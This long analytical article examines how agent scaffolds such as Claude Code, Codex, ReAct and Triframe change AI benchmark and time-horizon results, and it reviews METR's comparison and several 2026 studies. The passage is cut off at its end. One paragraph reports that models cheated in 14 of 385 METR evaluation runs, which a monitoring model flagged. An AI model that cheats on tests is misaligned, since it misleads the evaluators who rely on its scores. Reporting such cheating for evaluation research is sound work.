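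Simplicity doesn't explain the generalist scaffold's low scores. Anthropic reported 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5 on the full benchmark, averaged over ten trials, using a scaffold with only a bash tool and a file-editing tool. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports 74.9% for GPT-5. These figures cover more tasks than HAL's sample, and the reasoning effort may differ, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap between 12% and 75%.

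### How a poorly suited scaffold misleads

With SWE-Agent, GPT-5 fixed nearly half of the bugs, but with the generalist agent it fixed only about one in eight of the same bugs. A company that saw only the generalist scores would rank GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 correctly, but might decide that neither model was worth using.

The CORE-Bench ranking was wrong as well. For about a week, HAL's published results placed Anthropic's newest Opus model below its predecessor at reproducing research. Someone tracking how soon AI could automate parts of science might have concluded that progress had stalled, even though one model-scaffold pair was about to solve nearly the whole benchmark.

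Unless the model took shortcuts, each of these scores is a lower bound on what it can do. On CORE-Bench v1.1, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two runs had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of the three scaffolds, as did GPT-5.4, even though it scored only 51% in CORE-Agent.

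## METR's test of Claude Code and Codex against its own scaffolds

On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in the benchmark's own scaffold. In February 2026, METR ran the same model in Claude Code on its own software tasks and found no sign of a gain over a plain ReAct loop. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, where the model did no better than in METR's scaffold and perhaps slightly worse.

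### The time horizon

METR reports its results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It measures task length by paying skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averaging the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, which its researcher David Rein discusses in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

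The curve is logistic. For a task that takes a person time t, the log odds of success are

β × (log H − log t)

where H is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A tenfold increase in t should therefore make a task harder by the same amount wherever it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this is roughly true except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. The exception matters little for models with horizons of several hours.

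METR uses the horizon to judge whether models are becoming dangerous, so a weak scaffold could lead it to underestimate a risk. In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, in a deliberately aggressive projection, estimated that OpenAI's models would reach a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even 20 hours too short for a model to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying. If another scaffold had doubled the model's horizon, the same projection would have given about 27 hours.

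### ReAct, Triframe and the two products

Most of METR's measurements use either a plain ReAct loop or Triframe, which adds a round of deliberation before every action. An adviser suggests a strategy, several actors each propose an action in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

Suppose a program the model wrote fails a test. The adviser might recommend finding the cause before changing any code. One actor might then propose printing the full error message, another trying a simpler input, and a third rewriting the function. If two raters compared the proposals, choosing this one action would take six model calls, while ReAct would need only one.

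Codex works much like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent also runs a simple loop, but it can start subagents to search a codebase or plan its next steps. Both products' prompts are much more elaborate than those in METR's scaffolds and include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

Anthropic and OpenAI also optimized these products for their own models. METR originally built Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but thinks it suits reasoning models in general. Skeptics of METR's results had argued that such heavily engineered products as Claude Code and Codex should achieve much longer horizons. METR had already tried Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 in 2025 and seen no major improvement.

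### How METR ran the comparison

In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite and moved its evaluations to Inspect. It already had results from that suite for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe when it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Product | Initial token budget | Bootstrap samples with the product ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
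| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

METR ran Claude Code and Codex through Inspect SWE with two additions. One showed the agent how much of its token budget remained, and the other retried model calls that timed out. Because of a scoring problem, METR left out the token messages on one of the 69 task families in HCAST, the largest collection in the suite.

METR then looked for tasks on which a product had done much worse than METR's own scaffold, and read the transcripts of those runs for technical faults. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. Since METR chose tasks on which the products had fallen behind, this check could only help them, and it can't be the reason they failed to win.

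A language model also scanned every run for cheating, and METR reviewed the runs it flagged. Without this check, a scaffold in which the model cheated slightly more often could have looked much better. In the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR found 14 cheating runs among 385, and counting them as failures cut the horizon from 3 hours and 48 minutes to about 2 hours and 45 minutes.

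Claude Code and Codex might also need more tokens than METR's scaffolds do. To check, METR calculated how each agent would have scored with smaller budgets, counting any run that didn't finish within the smaller budget as a failure. If the score stops rising well before the full budget is used, more tokens probably won't help. The score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't leveled off as much as METR wanted, so METR ran it again with 32 million tokens. The preliminary horizon barely changed. METR reports no similar re-run for GPT-5 in Codex.

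### What the bootstrap shares mean

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in a test. The researcher draws tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size as the original. They then recalculate both horizons, note which is longer, and repeat the process many times.

For Opus 4.5, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. For GPT-5, Triframe came out ahead of Codex in 85.5%. This is fairly weak evidence that Triframe is better, because the usual standard of significance requires one scaffold to lead in at least 97.5%.

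A bootstrap share also doesn't measure the size of a difference. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio between the two horizons follows a bell curve across the samples. Codex would then be ahead in 14.5% of the samples in both of the following invented cases.

| Invented case | Codex's horizon compared with Triframe's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Precise measurement | 21% shorter | 49% shorter to 22% longer |
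| Imprecise measurement | 35% shorter | 71% shorter to 44% longer |

With the spread in the second case, an even split like the one for Opus 4.5 would be compatible with Claude Code either doubling the time horizon or halving it. "No significant difference" is a weaker claim than "the same" because a small or noisy study can fail to detect a large difference.

The comparison between scaffolds should be more precise than the wide intervals around single horizons suggest. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. But both scaffolds ran on the same tasks, so a sample with many hard tasks lowers both horizons together. Errors in the human completion times also partly cancel. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, but such a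 correction would raise them for both scaffolds.

To show that two scaffolds perform the same, a study has to choose a margin too small to matter and show that the whole interval for the difference fits inside it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) did this with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Averaged over four models, the scaffolds differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2, which rules out an average difference of more than two points. For Claude Opus 5.5 alone, Claude Code led by 2.0 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.9, so the difference for that model is probably real but small.

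METR drew the more modest conclusion that using Claude Code and Codex "doesn't make a huge difference" for these two models, which is a fair reading of the results.

### Interactive and unattended use

METR reported that GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report to a user who wasn't there, with offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." METR suspected that the model didn't realize the test was fully automated, and that the lack of dialogue might have taken it outside the situations it was trained for.

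In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan and only identified its solution as poor at the fourth step. It submitted it anyway instead of going back. METR wondered whether the model was reluctant to uncheck items on its to-do list.

In another task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used up most of its queries with an automated script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from them.

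A programmer working with Claude Code or Codex could have limited the damage in most of these cases by answering the offer to commit the changes, rejecting the poor solution and asking for a different approach, or stopping the script after the first few wasted queries. In an unattended run, nobody corrects the agent, and METR scores whatever the agent submits.

Good behavior also differs between the two settings. When instructions are ambiguous, an agent with a user present should often ask for clarification, but one working alone has to make a sensible guess and continue. Stopping early to show a partial result can save a user time, but it may cause the agent to fail an automated test.

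Most people use these products interactively, so METR didn't find it surprising that they had no clear advantage on its tasks.

These examples are anecdotes. METR doesn't say how often the same model made similar mistakes in ReAct or Triframe, so it isn't clear that the products caused them, and Opus 4.5 might have wasted its queries in any scaffold.

### The choice of opponent

METR also had preliminary results for Opus 4.5 in Triframe and GPT-5 in ReAct. It gave no figures, but Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. If so, which of the two scaffolds works better depends on the model, even though METR didn't specifically optimize either one for either model family.

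If the pattern is real, METR compared each product with the better of its two scaffolds for that model. This is the right comparison for testing whether METR underestimates what models can do, but it's less suitable for judging the quality of Codex. Codex runs a simple loop, as ReAct does, and GPT-5 seems to benefit from Triframe's extra deliberation. Codex may have fallen behind because it lacks that deliberation, rather than because of its prompts or interactive design. Comparing GPT-5's performance in Codex and ReAct would help separate these explanations.

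METR's horizons for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 also come from different scaffolds, which may account for part of the gap between them.

### Rough wrappers and the missing Codex model

METR described its versions of the two products as unpolished and thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agents not to give up early, could improve them moderately. It also had some trouble with timeouts, but didn't expect them to have affected the horizons much. Both problems would have lowered the products' results, so a well-adapted Claude Code or Codex might still have a modest advantage over METR's scaffolds, though those could presumably improve with more work too.

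METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI made for Codex. It chose GPT-5 to allow a direct comparison with Triframe, but conceded that GPT-5-Codex might be much better at using Codex. It doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon, which still leaves room for a large effect.

The earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max provides some evidence on this point, since OpenAI made that model for Codex too. METR estimated its horizon at under an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's. However, METR couldn't run all of these scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and the Codex gap is large enough that a faulty setup could explain part of it. The result makes a big hidden advantage for Codex less likely, but it doesn't replace a test of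 GPT-5-Codex.

### Newer models

METR can now choose Claude Code or Codex, among other scaffolds, when it tries out a new model on its development set, so the official result could come from either product.

Repeating the February comparison with stronger models on the same tasks would be less informative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that the model had nearly saturated the tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

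In November 2026, METR published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The February result may not hold for such tasks. For example, compaction and to-do lists could matter more when a task takes a person several weeks.

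*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared native and neutral scaffolds using newer models on long AI research and development tasks, which resemble some of METR's. It ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in Claude Code, in each model's native scaffold and in OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order each time. No model's best score from three attempts varied by more than 0.035 between scaffolds. GPT-5.5's average over three attempts was only 0.005 higher in Codex than in OpenCode.

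In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested models on 80 private coding tasks that they were unlikely to have seen in training. Each model ran both in its developer's agent software and in deepagents, an open-source scaffold that works with many companies' models.

| Model | Native scaffold | deepagents | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
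| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Like METR, Arjmandi found no significant average difference between scaffolds for either model. The intervals are too wide to show that the scaffolds perform the same, but an advantage of ten points or more for the native scaffolds is unlikely on this set of tasks.

The average for Opus 4.8 also combines opposite results on two kinds of work. The native scaffold trailed by 9.0 points on 61 tasks from real software projects and led by 23.7 points on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. METR's suite also mixes different kinds of work, so its even result for Opus 4.5 could include a similar split.

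## Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

METR tested each product with only one model, so its comparison can't show whether GPT-5 would have done better in Claude Code than in Codex. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used a factorial design, which can answer that kind of question, to test five models and three scaffolds in Inspect. Starace preregistered four hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting any data, so readers can check which results he predicted and where he departed from the plan.

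### The questions and the scaffolds

GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions that require web searches, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In *GAIA* (2023), Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues reported that people answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly. One question asks for the last word before the second chorus of the fifth single from Michael Jackson's sixth studio album. Scoring requires an exact match, so an agent that adds an explanation to the right answer can be marked wrong.

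According to HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Level 1 questions usually need one tool or a short chain of reasoning, and Level 2 questions combine several tools and steps. Starace used 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 questions, all with publicly available answers, and left out the harder Level 3 questions.

The baseline scaffold was the ready-made GAIA agent from Inspect's collection of evaluations, a ReAct loop much like react().

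Planner-actor-rater divides the work into three roles, and the model under test plays all three. For the song question, the planner might list three steps: identify the album, find the order of its singles and look up the lyrics. The actor carries out the plan with tools and submits an answer. The rater then accepts the answer or rejects it with a reason, and after a rejection the planner revises the plan. The preregistration called this scaffold "triframe-style", but Starace renamed it because METR's Triframe works quite differently.

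Planner-then-executor has no rater. The model writes a plan without using any tools, then carries it out in a fresh conversation.

The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each of the 15 model-scaffold pairs tried each question three times, for a planned total of 6,255 runs. Of these, 5,907 finished. All 348 unfinished runs involved Claude models, and one software defect caused 314 of them. Some of the others didn't finish because a content filter kept blocking the Claude models' replies to the song question.

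### Best and worst scaffold for each model

The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. In the columns for all runs, an unfinished run counts as a wrong answer. The other columns leave out the 314 runs that the defect spoiled.

| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, without spoiled runs | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, without spoiled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
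| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The largest gap is for Opus at Level 2, where it scored 55.8% with ReAct and 83.7% with planner-actor-rater.

The smaller gaps may be due to chance. The best score minus the worst can't be negative, so even three equally good scaffolds would show a gap. Judging by the width of Starace's confidence intervals, chance alone would give GPT-5.5 a gap of about four points at Level 2. Its measured gap of 5.8 is therefore weak evidence that the scaffold affects its score, and no two scaffolds differed significantly for this model.

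Gemini with planner-then-executor was the most attractive pair for a buyer. It had the highest Level 2 score, 86.0%, and the lowest cost, about $0.23 per correct answer, compared with about $1.20 for Sonnet with planner-actor-rater.

### What became of the four hypotheses

Starace predicted a gap of at least ten points between scaffolds for at least one model at Level 1. Haiku exceeded this, answering 46% of the questions correctly with either ReAct or planner-actor-rater but only 23% with planner-then-executor.

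He also expected planner-then-executor to help most on questions with attached documents, such as spreadsheets and PDFs, where planning seems useful. The test compared its advantage over ReAct on these questions with its advantage on all the others. Of ten combinations of model and level, one supported the prediction, four contradicted it and five were inconclusive. The supporting result disappeared without the spoiled runs. The prediction failed, but this was a poor test of the idea behind it, because only 16 questions had such documents, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already solved all the Level 2 ones with ReAct, so planning couldn't have helped them there.

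Another prediction was that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. With the spoiled runs excluded, planner-actor-rater raised the Level 2 scores of the three Claude models by 19 to 28 points. Gemini gained six points and GPT-5.5 gained two, but neither gain was significant. At Level 1, only Sonnet gained significantly. Starace concludes that the benefit depends on the model's family rather than its strength.

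One prediction was that the three flagship models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) would depend less on the scaffold than Sonnet and Haiku. If so, evaluators could worry less about scaffolds as models improve. Without the spoiled runs, the Claude models' Level 1 gaps shrink as the models get stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, the gaps are 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest Claude model has the largest gap. Starace therefore rejects the prediction.

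The prediction did not hold for every model, but the averages still fit it. At Level 2, the average gap is 17 points for the three flagships and 24 for Sonnet and Haiku.

### The test for an interaction

Starace used a mixed-effects logistic regression to test whether the scaffolds' effects differed between models. The regression uses the model, scaffold and GAIA level to estimate the chance that a run succeeds, and it gives each question its own difficulty.

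Starace fitted the regression once assuming that a scaffold changes the log odds of success by the same amount for every model, and once letting that amount vary between models, which adds eight adjustable numbers. Extra numbers always improve the fit a little, so Starace tested whether the improvement was larger than chance would explain. If the scaffold's effect were the same for every model, the test statistic would average about 8 and exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. It was 83 with all runs and 122 without the spoiled ones.

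The test probably overstates the evidence somewhat. After adjusting for a question's difficulty, it treats a pair's three attempts at that question as independent, but a model that misreads a question once may well misread it again. In the worst case, where all three attempts always gave the same result, the statistic would be roughly a third as large, or about 28, and the interaction would still be hard to dismiss as chance.

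The test can't tell what caused the interaction. It compares the scaffolds as Starace ran them, including their tools.

### Different tools in the baseline

The preregistration specified the same tools for every scaffold, but ReAct ran with the tools that came with Inspect's GAIA agent, which were bash, python and the old web_browser() tool. The other two scaffolds had bash, python, a text editor and web_search(), which used each provider's own search where available. As Starace acknowledges, only the comparison between planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor holds the tools fixed.

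The table shows all three comparisons at Level 2, in percentage points and without the spoiled runs.

| Model | Planner-actor-rater minus ReAct (different tools) | Planner-then-executor minus ReAct (different tools) | Planner-actor-rater minus planner-then-executor (same tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.3 | −6.9 | +26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +22.1 | +18.6 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +27.9 | +26.6 | +1.3 |
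| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +5.8 | +16.7 | −10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.6 | +5.8 | −4.3 |

Opus gained almost as much from planner-then-executor as from planner-actor-rater, so the rater can't explain much of its 28-point gap. The two scaffolds share a planner and provider search, and either could account for the gain. Running the ReAct loop with web_search() and the text editor would have helped separate their effects.

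The same problem affects Starace's conclusion about model families. The Claude models may have gained more than the others because Anthropic's search was a bigger improvement on the old browser tool, not because they work better in several roles.

It also affects his finding that ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per Level 2 run, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. A browser needs separate calls to open a page and follow a link, while a single search can return several results.

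With the tools held fixed, the results fit Starace's rejected prediction much better. The Level 2 gap falls from 26 points for Haiku to 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Gemini's 11-point gap doesn't fit the pattern, and five models are too few to establish a general rule. But the experiment is no longer good evidence that stronger models depend on the scaffold as much as weaker ones do.

Haiku's Level 1 score still differs by 23 points between two scaffolds with the same tools (95% interval 14 to 33), so the prediction of a ten-point gap holds. Which scaffold is better also still depends on the model. At Level 2, Haiku did significantly better with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini did significantly better with planner-then-executor. Even with every unfinished run counted as a failure, the scaffold differences for the two models are 31 points apart, about five standard errors.

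The 28-point gap is a real difference between scaffolds, since a scaffold includes its tools, but it doesn't measure the benefit of adding a planner and a rater. An evaluator who ran Opus in Inspect's ready-made GAIA agent would have got about 56% and might have badly underestimated the model.

### Runs lost to a software defect

Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's API began to return an error code that Anthropic's Python package didn't recognize. The code appeared when a model tried to fetch a web page after Inspect's compaction had removed the message containing the page's address. The package failed to process the reply, so the next request was invalid and the run ended. Starace patched the package before the third round of attempts, but many runs still ended after the same error. None of the 314 spoiled runs used ReAct, which had the browser instead.

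The defect therefore lowered the Claude models' scores in two of the three scaffolds. With planner-actor-rater at Level 2, Opus answered correctly in 180 of 258 runs, or 69.8%. Leaving out 43 spoiled runs raises that to 180 of 215, or 83.7%. Its ReAct score doesn't change, so planner-actor-rater's lead over ReAct doubles from 14 to 28 points. At Level 1, where the defect had made ReAct look better than the other scaffolds, the same correction shrinks Opus's gap from 13 points to 3.

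Counting the spoiled runs as failures lowers the scaffold's score because of a fault in other software. Leaving them out assumes Opus would have solved those questions as often as the rest. That rate is probably too high, because long conversations are more likely to need compaction and tend to come from harder questions. The gap would be 14 points if Opus had failed all 43 runs and 31 points if it had solved them all. The defect affected none of Opus's first attempts, so comparing only those would give a fairer estimate.

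The choice also affects the ranking of models. With planner-actor-rater at Level 2, Opus comes first if the spoiled runs are left out and third, behind GPT-5.5 and Gemini, if they count as failures.

Starace also departed from the plan by running all the models without reasoning, because its cost had varied unpredictably in pilot runs. This keeps the conditions nominally equal but limits how far the results apply to normal use. A written plan may help most when a model can't reason privately first, so the advantage of the planning scaffolds could shrink with reasoning on. But Starace left the reasoning setting unspecified rather than turning it off, so the models weren't on equal terms if any provider's default included some reasoning.

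### Four scaffolds on tau-bench retail

Starace's three attempts per question average out some of the luck in individual runs. A smaller experiment shows how much that luck can matter. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in each of the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, using the same 15 retail tasks and one run per task. Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the customer in every run, and only the scaffold setting changed between runs of the same model.

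| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| react | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o scored 0.267 lower, or four tasks fewer, under react than under tool-calling. It tied with Sonnet under act but came last under react, so the ranking seems to depend on the scaffold.

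Zhang and colleagues then reran Sonnet with tool-calling without changing anything. Even though they had set the temperature to zero, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because it solved two tasks that it had failed the first time.

Two identical runs differed by two tasks, so the four-task drop may be partly noise. If that difference is typical, four identical scaffolds would show a gap of two or three tasks between best and worst by chance alone. The actual gaps are three tasks for Sonnet, three for Haiku and four for GPT-4o. One rerun gives only a rough estimate of the noise, but it is enough to cast doubt on most of the differences in the table.

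A test on the individual tasks leads to the same conclusion. GPT-4o solved six tasks only with tool-calling and two only with react. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. The best evidence for a scaffold effect is that react came last for all three models. With four equally good scaffolds, the same one would come last every time in about one experiment in sixteen, so even this result is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues sensibly present the scores as estimates and don't claim to have proved a difference.

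### Run-to-run noise as a yardstick

Larger studies also find noise at temperature zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, repeating each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and a small early difference could lead to a completely different solution.

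Whether one run per scaffold is enough to detect a difference depends on how large the difference is relative to the noise. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model trained in a scaffold called R2E-Gym, averaged 34.4% there and 31.4% in nano-agent, the researchers' own minimal scaffold. Ten runs in each are enough to establish this three-point difference, but with one run in each, the measured difference could easily have been anywhere from zero to six points. Mistral's Devstral-2 averaged 34.9% in R2E-Gym and 63.5% in nano-agent, a gap large enough to detect with a single run in each.

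By this measure, run-to-run noise can't explain the large gaps on GAIA. Each Level 2 score combines up to 258 runs, so luck in individual runs gives it a standard deviation of about three points at most. Opus's gap of 14 or 28 points is far larger than that, and the doubts about it concern tools and spoiled runs. Luck could easily explain the 1.3-point difference between Opus's two planning scaffolds.

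Repeating runs matters even more when the whole evaluation is a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three outside coding agents, each with two models, improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each pair of agent and model 52 times. The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy scale, slightly more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairs' averages. When they compared pairs using three runs of each, the weaker pair scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliably detecting the differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

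## One model in several coding scaffolds

Experiments on coding tasks have produced different results on how much the scaffold matters. One from May 2026 found almost eight times as much variation between scaffolds as between models. Others, which tested finished products, found that switching scaffolds usually changed the solve rate by only a few points, though it could multiply the cost.

### A grid of three models and three scaffolds

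Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks, among models of similar strength. To test this, they ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds of their own on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model-scaffold pair tried every task twice, with at most 50 steps per attempt. (The tau-bench experiment came from a different paper, by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues.)

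The minimal scaffold keeps every earlier step in the conversation, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved scaffold summarizes older steps, retrieves the five most relevant ones, gives clearer error messages and retries failed tool calls up to three times. The full scaffold also has the model check its work after each step, watches for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

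| Percent of tasks solved | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal scaffold | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 1.72 |
| Improved scaffold | 58.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Full scaffold | 63.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GPT-5.4's three scores average 59, and they lie 4, 0.5 and 4.5 points from that mean. The squares are 16, 0.25 and 20.25, so the variance is their average, 12.17. The three variances across scaffolds average 18.48 and the three across models average 2.37, a ratio of 7.8.

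Both averages include the interaction between model and scaffold. When it is separated out, the main effect is 16.7 for scaffolds and 0.6 for models, and the interaction is 1.8. The scaffolds therefore mostly raised all three models' scores together, which wouldn't affect a comparison of models within one scaffold.

The paper also counts ranking reversals, where two models change places between two scaffolds. GPT-5.4 beats GLM-5.1 in the minimal and improved scaffolds but loses in the full one, which counts as two reversals. Three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds give nine comparisons, six of which are reversals.

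Six is the highest possible count, because any two models can change places in at most two of the three pairs of scaffolds. But chance alone would often produce it. If each scaffold ranked the three models at random, the count would average 4.5 and reach six in 47% of experiments.

Two of the reversals depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold, which is one extra success in 200 attempts. The paper's appendix gives the scores for each run. In the first run, these two models tied in the improved scaffold, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 tied in the minimal one, and only three of the six reversals appear. All six appear in the second run.

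### Similar models and dissimilar scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because they had almost the same score on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), and they designed the scaffolds to differ. Both choices raise the ratio. If a hypothetical model that scored 20 points lower in every scaffold replaced GPT-5.4, the average variance across scaffolds would stay at 18.48, but the average variance across models would rise to about 79, and the ratio would fall from 7.8 to 0.23.

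That wouldn't refute the paper's thesis, which covers only models of comparable strength. But it makes the 7.8 rather uninformative, since models picked for their similarity will differ less than scaffolds built to be different. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet has a good test of whether models are comparable (leaderboard scores depend on scaffolds) or a standard way to measure how different two scaffolds are.

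Excluding the minimal scaffold also lowers the ratio considerably, to 3.3. According to the paper's log analysis, agents in this scaffold often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps, so a higher step limit might have narrowed the gap.

Even the full scaffold seems weak. GPT-5.4 solved 63.5% of the tasks with it, whereas OpenAI reported 74.9% for the older GPT-5 on the full benchmark. The 100 tasks have roughly the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark, so the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the shortfall. The 50-step limit and the cap of 4,096 tokens on each reply are more likely causes.

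The two runs of each pair also agree surprisingly well, never differing by more than one task in 100. When Liu and Han reran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks from the same benchmark, 6% to 8% of the outcomes changed. At that rate, nine pairs of runs would all be this close in at most about one in a thousand experiments. Either the three models were unusually consistent or the two runs understate the noise.

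A poor scaffold can lower scores a lot. In the grid, the average score rose by ten points from the minimal scaffold to the full one, and all three models improved at each step, which is very unlikely to be luck.

### Finished products compared with reruns

Liu and Han's experiment, which found almost no average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, also included OpenCode and covered seven models. Most usefully, it compares each change of scaffold with a rerun of the same model in the same scaffold. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did a change of scaffold. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%.

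Zhang and colleagues say their thesis would fail if a factorial experiment with comparable models found more variance across models than across scaffolds. Four of Liu and Han's models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview) averaged between 43% and 53% on the hard tasks, so they are fairly close in strength. Applying the same formula to their scores gives a ratio of about 0.4, so the model mattered more than the scaffold. Each score comes from only one or two runs of 45 tasks, so this is weak evidence against the thesis, but it suggests that the ratio of 7.8 doesn't carry over to scaffolds people actually use.

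Simplicity alone doesn't explain the minimal scaffold's low scores either. mini-SWE-agent also keeps the whole conversation and offers only one tool, yet it performed about as well as Claude Code. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps instead of 50.

Large effects did appear for particular pairs of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set of tasks. Judging by the logs, this is probably because Claude Code asks the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit, while OpenCode doesn't. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit, 33 failed. Raising the limit improved results on the affected tasks, but not by a statistically significant amount.

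With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two were less than two points apart on the other 445. A buyer would avoid OpenCode after reading only the Qwen result but choose it after reading only the DeepSeek result on hard tasks.

Small experiments can miss such effects. Liu and Han calculate that one run per scaffold on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, one run would detect a five-point difference about 80% of the time.

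### Similar pass rates, very different token counts

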